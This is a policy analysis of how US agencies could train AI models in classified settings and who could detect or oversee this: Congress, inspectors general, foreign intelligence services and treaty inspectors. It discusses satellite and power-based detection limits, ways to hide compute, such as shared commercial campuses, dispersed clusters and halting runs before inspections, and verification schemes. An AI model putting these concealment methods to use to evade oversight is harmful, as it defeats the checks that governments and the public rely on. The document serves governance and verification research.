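Under section 119 of Title 10, the Defense Department must notify the defense committees in Congress and wait 30 days before starting such a program. Those committees are the armed services committees and the appropriations committees, with their defense subcommittees. The department must also send them annual reports that briefly describe each program and give its cost. Intelligence agencies call their equivalents controlled access programs. Section 501A of the National Security Act generally requires agencies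 to notify Congress before creating one and to brief it on all of them at least twice a year.

A notice describes the program, which might have begun years before anyone thought of training a model. If the managers of a missile-tracking program later decide to train one, the committees may learn of it only from a brief entry in the next annual report, or not at all if the managers consider the model a minor part of the program's work.

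For the most sensitive military programs, the defense secretary can waive the normal reports to Congress and inform only the chair and senior minority member of each defense committee, a dozen people at most. Similarly, in extraordinary circumstances the president may disclose a covert action only to the "Gang of Eight", who are the party leaders in both chambers and the senior member from each party on the two intelligence committees. An agency might train a model for a covert action and treat the training as part of the same secret, although training a model is not itself a covert action.

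Members of Congress who are briefed on a secret program may still be unable to judge it. After a 2003 briefing on the NSA's warrantless surveillance program, Senator Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he felt unable to evaluate it because he was not a technician or a lawyer and could not consult staff. A senator who learned that an agency had used 3 × 10^26 operations in a training run would face much the same difficulty.

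Separate secrecy systems can also split knowledge of a program among congressional committees. The Senate Intelligence Committee has complained that "siloes" between military and intelligence special access programs impede its oversight of space activities. The defense committees have sometimes given it one-time access to selected military programs. The same problem could arise with AI if an intelligence agency trained a model and a military program then adapted it for weapons. One set of committees would know about the training and another about the adaptation, and perhaps no one in Congress would know about both.

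### Why Commerce has no right to ask

Most reporting proposals give the Commerce Department a role because it regulates companies. The power it used to survey AI developers almost certainly does not cover federal agencies. NSPM-11 is addressed to 15 senior officials, including the secretary of state and the national cyber director, but not to the secretary of commerce.

The Commerce Department has a small role in policy on classified clouds, but that role doesn't entitle it to know what an intelligence agency is running. Under NSPM-12, the commerce secretary may recommend an adviser to the committee on national security systems, and the department's chief information officer helps prepare a report on classified cloud services for civilian agencies.

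The government's AI testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), works with developers that agree to cooperate. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a bill in June to establish the center in law. Making CAISI permanent would help it keep expert staff, but would not by itself give them access to a classified project. An agency could invite CAISI employees with security clearances to test a model, or it could choose not to tell them the model exists.

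Congress seems more interested in sending information the other way. The Senate's intelligence bill would require the Director of National Intelligence to report to the president and the intelligence committees on the risks of an AI export at least 90 days before Commerce licenses it.

| Who | Right to notice of a training run | Right to ask | Main authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authorizing official | Notice of the system, not each run | Yes | ICD 503 or Defense Department Instruction 8510.01 |
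| Agency chief information officer | Notice of the system, not each run | Yes | Federal Information Security Modernization Act; NSPM-12 |
| Director of national intelligence | None specific to training | Yes, for intelligence agencies | National Security Act, section 102A |
| Defense secretary | None specific to training | Yes, within the department | Title 10, section 113 |
| NSA director | None | Yes, for security purposes | NSPM-12 |
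| Inspectors general | None | Yes, unless the agency head blocks the inquiry | Inspector General Act and separate intelligence laws |
| Intelligence committees | If the run is a significant intelligence activity | Yes | National Security Act, sections 501 and 502 |
| Armed services committees | Notice of special access programs, not each run | Yes | Title 10, section 119; Congress's power to investigate |
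| Appropriations committees | Notice of spending and special access programs | Yes | Congress's power over spending; Title 10, section 119 |
| Government Accountability Office | None | Yes, but with weak enforcement in intelligence matters | Title 31, section 716; ICD 114 |
| Commerce Department and CAISI | None | None | None |

### A classified report and a public count

The main gap in this list is that most of these people can ask about a training run but have no way of knowing when to. A reporting duty would fill that gap, and the report could be short. It would need to list the agency, the number of chips, the dates, the expected number of operations, the model from which training started and the official responsible. It would not have to describe the training data or the mission.

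Agencies already have a way to report a training run. NSPM-12 requires the Committee on National Security Systems to maintain a shared site on unclassified, Secret and Top Secret networks. A report on a Top Secret run could go into a restricted part of the Top Secret site. Reports on runs in special access programs would need a separate route, perhaps through the Defense Department office that tracks all such programs.

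Choosing who should receive the report is harder. The committee's permanent staff come from the NSA, which might be training models itself. Commerce is more independent, and the Senate's intelligence bill would put a counterintelligence office there, with cleared staff who could receive secret files. But that office would have a different job, and Commerce could not do much with a report about an agency it doesn't regulate. The agency's inspector general and the congressional intelligence or armed services committees would be more useful recipients because they have the authority to follow up.

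Congress as a whole needs much less detail. A yearly classified count could show how many runs passed the threshold, how large they were and how many took place in special access programs. The rule would have to define which runs count. The total could reach the hundreds if every adapted copy of a large commercial model counted because of its original training, but it might be zero for several years if only new computing operations counted.

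An unclassified summary could give the total as a broad range. Small numbers would be a problem, because a foreign intelligence service would learn from a change from zero to one that somebody had begun. Publishing a year late and making the lowest range "zero to four" would both help. The government already publishes a total for the intelligence budget while hiding what is in it.

### The precedent of software flaws

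The government already has a procedure for sharing a comparably sensitive secret among agencies. When the NSA or another agency discovers a flaw in widely used software, it can tell the manufacturer so the flaw gets fixed, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into foreign computers. The government chooses between these options through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017.

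An agency that finds a previously unknown software flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, which alerts the other participating agencies within one business day. Those agencies then have five business days to say whether they have an interest in the outcome. A board drawn from ten departments and agencies weighs the flaw's value to spies against the danger to everyone who uses the software. The Commerce Department sits on the board with the CIA and the Defense Department, so the government already has a way to share secrets of this kind with Commerce.

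In the defense act for fiscal 2020, Congress required a classified report to the intelligence committees on how many security flaws agencies submitted, disclosed or excluded from review. A public appendix gives some of the totals. The first appendix showed that the government disclosed 39 flaws in 2023, but it did not include the number that agencies kept for themselves. A similar arrangement for training runs could combine a classified filing, a fuller count for the committees and a single public figure.

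A training-run report would inherit the precedent's weaknesses. Some software flaws never reach the board, for example because an agency obtained them from a partner under an agreement that forbids sharing. Officials running special access programs would surely seek a similar exemption for their training runs. Congress required a count of the excluded flaws, and a count of excluded training runs would at least show whether exclusion had become the norm.

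The board has to make a decision about each flaw, and delay can leave the public exposed to attack. A report on a training run would not need a decision, so fewer people would have to see it.

The process might expose a secret model by accident. AI is now good at finding software flaws, and an agency with a powerful new model could suddenly have hundreds to submit. Other members of the board would probably wonder where they came from. The Senate Intelligence Committee's bill would have the NSA director assess whether the process is adequate for flaws in AI systems and report to Congress. The NSA runs the process's secretariat, so it would be reviewing its own procedure.

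### Burden, leaks and self-policing

Agencies would complain about another form to fill in, and intelligence officials already produce so many reports that the Senate's bill would repeal some as outdated or duplicative. For a large run, though, the form would take a few hours on a project that spends a couple of hundred million dollars on computing, and the engineers will have calculated most of the figures anyway. The complaint is more reasonable for small adaptations, because if agencies had to report every model they fine-tuned, they would send so many notices that the important ones could go unread.

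Leaks are a more serious worry, since a file of training runs would be valuable to a foreign spy. Experience with software flaws is mildly reassuring. In the two most damaging public leaks of American hacking tools, a group called the Shadow Brokers exposed NSA tools in 2016 and 2017, and WikiLeaks exposed CIA tools in 2017. As far as is publicly known, neither leak came from the board that reviews flaws. The agencies that build and use a secret tool hold far more information about it than any reviewer does. A new list would still add some risk, which is a good reason to leave data and missions off it and to keep special access programs in a separate file.

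The hardest problem is that the agency would police itself. It would decide whether a run passed the threshold, write the report and control the clearances of anyone who wanted to check it. An agency determined to deceive Congress could choose not to file. NSPM-11 relies on the same people, because it makes commanders and agency heads responsible for keeping AI within the law.

An inspector general could check an agency's reports against the cloud company's bills and the readings from the chips, and the appropriations committees could check them against the budget. These checks would work best in a rented region, where the company has its own records and no obvious reason to falsify them. If the agency owned the machines, it would hold all of the evidence itself.

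A reporting duty would also give the engineers who keep the cluster running firmer grounds for a complaint. At present, a cleared Amazon or Oracle employee who sees an agency train an enormous model in secret may have nothing to complain about, because the agency has broken no rule. If the law required a report and the agency failed to file one, that employee could report a clear violation to the inspector general.

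## What foreign governments, inspectors and the public could detect

Outsiders could probably find a stand-alone classified site large enough to perform 10^26 operations in a few weeks, unless its owner worked hard to hide it. They could then roughly estimate its computing capacity. They would usually need a spy, a leak or an inspector to learn whether it was training a model. No treaty now gives foreign inspectors a right to enter AI data centers. The main proposals for such a treaty would have governments declare military and intelligence computing along with all other computing.

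### Finding a site

Chips turn nearly all of their electricity into heat, so a large data center needs cooling equipment that is hard to hide (Epoch AI, *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*). In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined how this equipment becomes harder to detect as sites get smaller. They measure size in H100-equivalents (the computing power of one H100 chip). The last column of the table assumes that the chips run at 40 percent of their rated speed.

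| H100-equivalents | Power | What the cooling looks like from above | Time to perform 10^26 operations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | About 100 megawatts | Very large cooling plants, usually with a substation and transmission lines | About a month |
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers | About 10 months |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | About 8 years |
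| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary air-conditioning units | About 80 years |

A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters. A row of cooling towers is unusual beside a building that small, since only 3 percent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones.

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, but acknowledge that this figure rests on a single analysis. The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote software to identify data centers. It found every site in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better with sharper images and more analysts.

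About 5,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs would draw 10 megawatts and could reach the 10^26 threshold in under eight months, or in about four if the engineers trained with 8-bit numbers. An agency willing to wait that long could therefore cross the threshold at a site that satellites might only just detect.

Searching a whole country is also harder than judging one image. Epoch AI maps large AI data centers from public sources, starting with news, satellite images and its own earlier research, according to its *Methodology*. It has warned that it may never hear of some obscure sites and that many sites below 100 megawatts could together hold a lot of computing power, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that the sites Epoch had identified held only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, although Epoch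 was looking only for large sites.

These limits all assume that nobody is trying to hide a site. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that 100,000 H100-equivalents could run on the seabed, but repairs there would be extremely difficult. Mines would be easier to maintain, and an ordinary industrial building would be the easiest to disguise because deliveries and staff would attract no attention. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can fully rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

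A government might avoid detection more easily by spreading its chips across several smaller sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and think a government could hide a cluster of that size. Twenty such clusters would contain 100,000 chips. To train one model together, they would have to exchange updates over long distances, and classified networks would add delays and encryption problems.

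The US government often makes little effort to hide its buildings, though it does hide what happens inside them. The NSA's data center in Bluffdale, Utah, was public knowledge before it opened. Australia announced its Top Secret cloud and the number of data centers but kept their locations secret. Companies also advertise for data center technicians with Top Secret clearances and name the town where they will work, which gives a foreign intelligence service a place to start looking.

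Permits can reveal a site before its cooling equipment arrives. A cloud company building on private land normally needs local building approval and a state air permit for its backup diesel generators, and the air permit application lists their number and size. A federal agency building on a military base can usually skip the local building permit but generally still needs the air permit. The Supreme Court ruled in *Hancock v. Train* (1976) that federal facilities didn't need state air permits, but Congress amended the Clean Air Act the next year to make them follow state rules. The president can exempt a facility when the country's paramount interest requires it.

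### Estimating how much computing it holds

Once analysts have found a site, they can use the size of its cooling plant to estimate how much heat the plant can remove, and therefore how much power the chips can draw. Dividing that power by the amount each chip needs gives an estimate of the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* combines this kind of method with regulatory filings and information on chip supply to study a Google data center in Nebraska. It estimates that the site has 237 megawatts of power for computing equipment, has computing capacity equivalent to 199,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and cost $9 billion.

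The weak step in estimating computing from power is identifying the chips inside. Epoch expects the Omaha site to reach 904,000 H100-equivalents by the third quarter of 2028 on 395 megawatts. That is about four and a half times the computing on less than twice the power, because Google is likely to install newer chips. An analyst who assumed the wrong generation of chips could be wrong by a factor of nearly three. Google's chips are fairly well documented, but a classified region might hold an unannounced mixture of old and new ones.

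Thermal images help show whether the machines are on. *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*, by the satellite company SatVu, advertises that the company can tell when a data center goes live from the heat of its chillers and substations. SatVu sells this service, but the physics is sound, and a building full of idle racks would look much cooler than one at work. Governments with their own satellites can presumably do this too, and others can buy some of the analysis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells its satellite-based estimates to companies.

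Utility records can be just as revealing. When the *Salt Lake Tribune* asked Bluffdale for the NSA data center's water bills, the NSA objected that anyone who knew the center's water use could work out its computing power. Utah's State Records Committee ordered the city to release the records in 2014.

Chip sales offer another way to estimate how large a hidden cluster could be. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that researchers could trace all but about a million of the rest, and they treat that number as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

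This limit works poorly for classified cloud regions, because the chips there are included in the count. If Amazon installs 100,000 GPUs for Secret and Top Secret customers, a researcher who traces them to Amazon has found the correct owner but still does not know that they are in a classified region or which agency is using them. An intelligence agency that rents its computing can hide it among the chips of a company known to own millions.

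Someone with access to sales records and serial numbers could learn more. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that even a classified program has probably bought its chips through channels that inspectors could trace. That is plausible for the United States, where nearly all advanced chips come from a few suppliers, but less certain for China, where smugglers may have brought in between 100,000 and a million H100s.

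Companies publish totals but rarely separate out classified work. Amazon's announced government expansion covers classified and unclassified regions together. Its securities filings report the whole cloud business as one segment with more than $100 billion in annual revenue, so outsiders could not detect a change in the CIA's spending on chips from those filings.

### A government hall on a commercial campus

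A cloud company could put a classified region in a secure building on a large commercial campus. The building would have its own guards and network but share a substation with the rest of the campus. Outsiders would find the region much harder to identify there than on a site of its own.

Suppose a campus the size of Google's in Omaha included a 20-megawatt government hall. The hall could power 10,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about four months. But it would account for only 8 percent of the campus's estimated power. Without knowing which chips the campus contains, an outside estimate of its computing capacity could easily be off by more than the hall's entire capacity.

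The way researchers count sites adds to the problem. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* treats neighboring buildings, usually within about 10 kilometers of one another, as a single data center if they have the same hardware owner or operator. This is sensible for measuring how much computing Google or Amazon has in one place, but it includes a government hall in the company's total without showing it separately. Permits don't show the hall separately either if the company applies in its own name for the whole campus.

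Analysts could more easily measure a hall with separate chillers, because they could estimate its heat from thermal images. An extra fence or guard post might suggest a government tenant, but banks and other companies also pay for separate, guarded halls. Even at well-studied commercial sites, analysts often have to guess who the user is. For example, Epoch lists Google DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks the entry "speculative".

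All of the power at a separate government site serves government work, so a single measurement of power use gives an upper limit on how much computing the agency could be running there. A foreign intelligence service would also have fewer buildings to watch and fewer employees to identify than at a campus shared with commercial customers. Agencies that want secrecy therefore have some reason to prefer a shared campus, although one accident or attack there could disrupt both commercial and classified work.

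### Telling whether a site is training a model

A satellite image cannot show what the chips are computing. Outsiders can usually learn, at most, how power use changes over time. Steady use day and night would suggest training rather than a chatbot for analysts, but scientific simulations look similar, and an agency could run other jobs when few analysts are using the chatbot.

More frequent power measurements would be more informative. Meta reported that when it trained Llama 3, its chips sometimes paused or restarted together, changing the data center's power demand by tens of megawatts at once. A spy who worked at the electricity company or had hacked its computers might see similar swings from a classified site, although batteries can smooth them out before they reach the grid. Scher and Thiergart think that even inspectors with some access to the site would find it difficult to identify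 an AI job from power readings if a government were trying to disguise it.

Human sources and documents are better than images at revealing what a computing facility is used for. An engineer can recognize a training run, and a budget document can show what it is for. In January 2014 the *Washington Post* used documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden to report that the agency was trying to build a quantum computer for breaking codes. Images of the buildings could not have revealed this project, which was part of a $79.7 million research program.

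The public cannot control when such leaks happen and may wait years for one. Foreign intelligence services can seek out sources, but they usually keep what they find to themselves. The Chinese government could therefore know about an American training run that was unknown to most members of Congress.

### What treaty proposals would require agencies to declare

A treaty limiting AI training would need a more dependable way to detect violations than leaks. Scher and Thiergart propose starting by tracking chips from the factory, because fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips and finding the chips later is harder. Countries would report every data center that housed AI chips and keep a register of the chips. Inspectors would count random samples and use cameras to check that nobody moved the rest.

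Scher and Thiergart count military data centers among those that might need monitoring, but they recognize that inspecting the data centers behind a government's classified networks would be politically difficult. They favor tracking AI chips partly because inspectors could then skip the many sensitive data centers that contain none. They recommend that governments avoid putting AI data centers inside sensitive military facilities, since this would make later verification much harder. The United States, however, plans to put very large AI clusters on classified networks.

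The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is far stricter. MIRI expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if developers build it with anything like current methods. The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the American threshold. Within 120 days, each country would have to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, including its location and the type and number of chips. Countries would have to update the list every 90 days.

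This duty has no exception for armies or intelligence agencies. It would even cover the single rack of GPUs that Nvidia donated to the Naval Postgraduate School. Once sensitive military and intelligence sites had declared their chips, the draft would allow more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors, but the sites would still have to prove that they were not doing banned work. If inspectors could not get enough assurance, the agency would have to switch the chips off.

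*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how countries could check compliance with whatever rules they agreed on, without proposing a particular limit on training. One of its example rules is a limit on frontier models specialized for military purposes. Organizations would declare the large clusters they owned and the work they ran on them, with "large" meaning roughly thousands of advanced chips for several months. Inspectors would then check that the declared work was real, that it followed the rules, and that nobody was using other chips or other hours for undeclared work. Because the duty to declare depends on the amount of computing, an agency running a few racks would be outside this scheme but inside MIRI's.

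Declaring the locations of secret sites would give a rival a list of targets. Baker and colleagues respond that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. Both governments accepted the risk because each received equivalent information in return. The risk might be harder to accept for a cloud region that also served allies, who would have to trust Washington's decision to tell a rival where their secrets were stored.

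### How inspectors could check without reading the data

Baker and colleagues rely heavily on "trusted clusters", small groups of machines that both governments have examined and can guard together. Suppose the NSA declared that it had spent three months adapting a model. It would put the code, data and intermediate versions of the model into the trusted cluster, which would repeat randomly chosen parts of the work and compare the results. Only a short answer, such as pass or fail, would leave the cluster. Meters on the NSA's main cluster would measure power use so inspectors could check whether the declared work accounted for all the computing the chips had done.

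The NSA would have to load its intelligence reports into a machine that Chinese engineers had helped to approve, even though in principle no foreign inspector would read them. Scher and Thiergart warn that it could take years for both sides to become confident that the hardware had no hidden back door. Baker and colleagues say that determined governments could probably get around the technical checks until researchers make substantial progress. To show that its chips had not been training a model, a nuclear weapons laboratory might also have to prove that they had been running a simulation it could not describe.

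A cruder method requires no access to code. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data center into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones between groups. The slow connections can carry the text of questions and answers, but not the large updates that chips exchange during ordinary large-scale training. An inspector would only have to check the cables and confirm that nobody had replaced them.

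Limiting communication between groups of chips would suit a classified region built to run finished models for analysts, but it would poorly suit one that also did large simulations. Training methods that exchange updates less often would make the limit less effective. It also would not stop small jobs, such as adapting a commercial model on a single rack, because all of the rack's chips would be in one group.

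MIRI's draft would cover that job, but no intelligence agency is likely to accept the conditions. The draft requires advance reports above 10^22 operations, and the earlier example of adapting a model to intelligence reports took 3 × 10^22. The agency would have to submit its training code and give the treaty organization's staff supervised access to all of the training data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve the run in writing.

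The draft includes precautions, such as access logs and a ban on inspectors removing storage devices, and its commentary mentions classified data as something they should protect. But the draft also forbids the treaty organization from keeping anything it learns secret from Washington or Beijing. The agency would realistically have to stop training on secrets or hide the work. Exempting small adaptations would remove this conflict but also allow changes that MIRI considers dangerous.

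The draft treaty provides for challenge inspections of suspected sites that a country has not declared. These begin when someone presents credible evidence of a violation. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, and officials from another country could search people and vehicles leaving in the meantime. A serious weakness is that every member of the treaty's executive council must consent to an inspection, and the first two members would be the United States and China. Each could veto an inspection of its own secret site, although a veto would look suspicious.

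The whistleblower provisions may matter more. They would cover contractors and public officials, void nondisclosure agreements for reports of violations, and forbid governments to prosecute people for making such reports. A cleared Amazon engineer could then lawfully tell the treaty organization about an undeclared training run, but Congress would have to make a large exception to American secrecy law before the engineer could feel safe doing so.

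MIRI also describes steps that governments could take before accepting such a treaty. In one, the United States and China would notify each other before major training runs and exchange confidential lists of data centers and their capacity each year. This seems much more plausible than admitting foreign inspectors to a Top Secret region. A U.S. agency would then have to report a major training run to China, even though no American law specifically requires it to tell Congress.

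### Managed access to chemical sites

Inspectors already have a way to visit secret facilities without learning everything inside them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, any member can demand a challenge inspection almost anywhere in another member's territory, including at a military base. The treaty's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that decision. Inspectors must reach the edge of the site within 36 hours of arriving in the country and enter it within 108.

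The host can then use managed access, which means negotiating what inspectors see. It may put away papers, cover equipment, log off computers and let inspectors choose a few rooms at random instead of entering them all. It may also limit chemical tests to checking whether a sample contains substances relevant to the treaty. If the host keeps inspectors out of an area, it must make every reasonable effort to show another way that nothing illegal is there.

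Some of this would transfer well to computing. Inspectors could choose racks at random and count the chips with the screens covered. Checking what the chips are doing would be harder, because inspectors would have to examine how they process secret data. A chemist can usually test for nerve agent without seeing any secrets, but logging off a data center's computers to protect the agency's secrets would also stop the activity that inspectors had come to examine.

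Chemical residues can remain in pipes and soil long after a factory has closed, but an agency could stop a training run, move the model to a few storage drives and give the chips another job well within 108 hours. MIRI's 24-hour limit would probably still leave enough time. Inspectors would therefore need records that the agency could not alter, from meters or secure chips installed long before any suspicion arose.

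The American record on chemical inspections is also discouraging. Congress's 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security, although the treaty contains no such veto. No member is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection, so there is no public evidence of how managed access would work in a real dispute.

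### The exclusion from nuclear inspections

The United States kept an even broader power for itself in nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries without nuclear weapons are not secretly making them. After inspectors learned how much Iraq had hidden before the 1991 Gulf War, the agency developed the Additional Protocol, an agreement under which countries disclose more of their nuclear work and let inspectors visit more places.

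The American version of the IAEA's Additional Protocol took effect in 2009. It follows the standard text but does not require the US to give the IAEA access to "activities with direct national security significance" or to related places and information. The US government decides what falls into that category. It can leave such a site out of its declarations and refuse a visit, or allow a visit under managed access.

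Other countries could tolerate this exclusion because the IAEA inspections were never meant to limit American nuclear weapons, which were already known to exist. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes the United States as a nuclear-armed state and does not require it to accept inspections. The United States volunteered for them, partly to show countries such as Germany and Japan that their civilian industries would not carry the burden alone.

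Under a treaty limiting AI training, China would want to know whether American agencies were secretly training models above the limit, and Washington would want to know the same about the Chinese army. If each government could exclude whatever it considered important to national security, the treaty would bind commercial developers but leave out the projects that most worried the other side. Such an exclusion could work in an agreement only to share information about commercial models, since nobody would rely on it to rule out a secret program.

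Chips are also harder to divide into civilian and military categories than nuclear sites are. An enrichment plant is huge and specialized, so a government cannot easily move it in or out of inspection. The same GPU can serve a bank one month and an intelligence agency the next if the company moves it to an accredited building. If a treaty excluded classified sites, those chips could legally leave the inspected total unless the treaty required countries to report the transfer.

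The United States has accepted closer inspection when Russia accepted the same. Under New START, the arms control treaty that expired in February 2026, Russian inspectors visited American missile bases and counted the warheads on selected missiles. Covers hid each warhead's design but left its outline visible. Inspectors could count racks of chips in a classified region in much the same way. But a warhead counts toward a limit wherever it is, while a rack of chips breaks a training limit only if someone uses it for a banned run, and no cover can hide the data while still showing inspectors whether that is happening.
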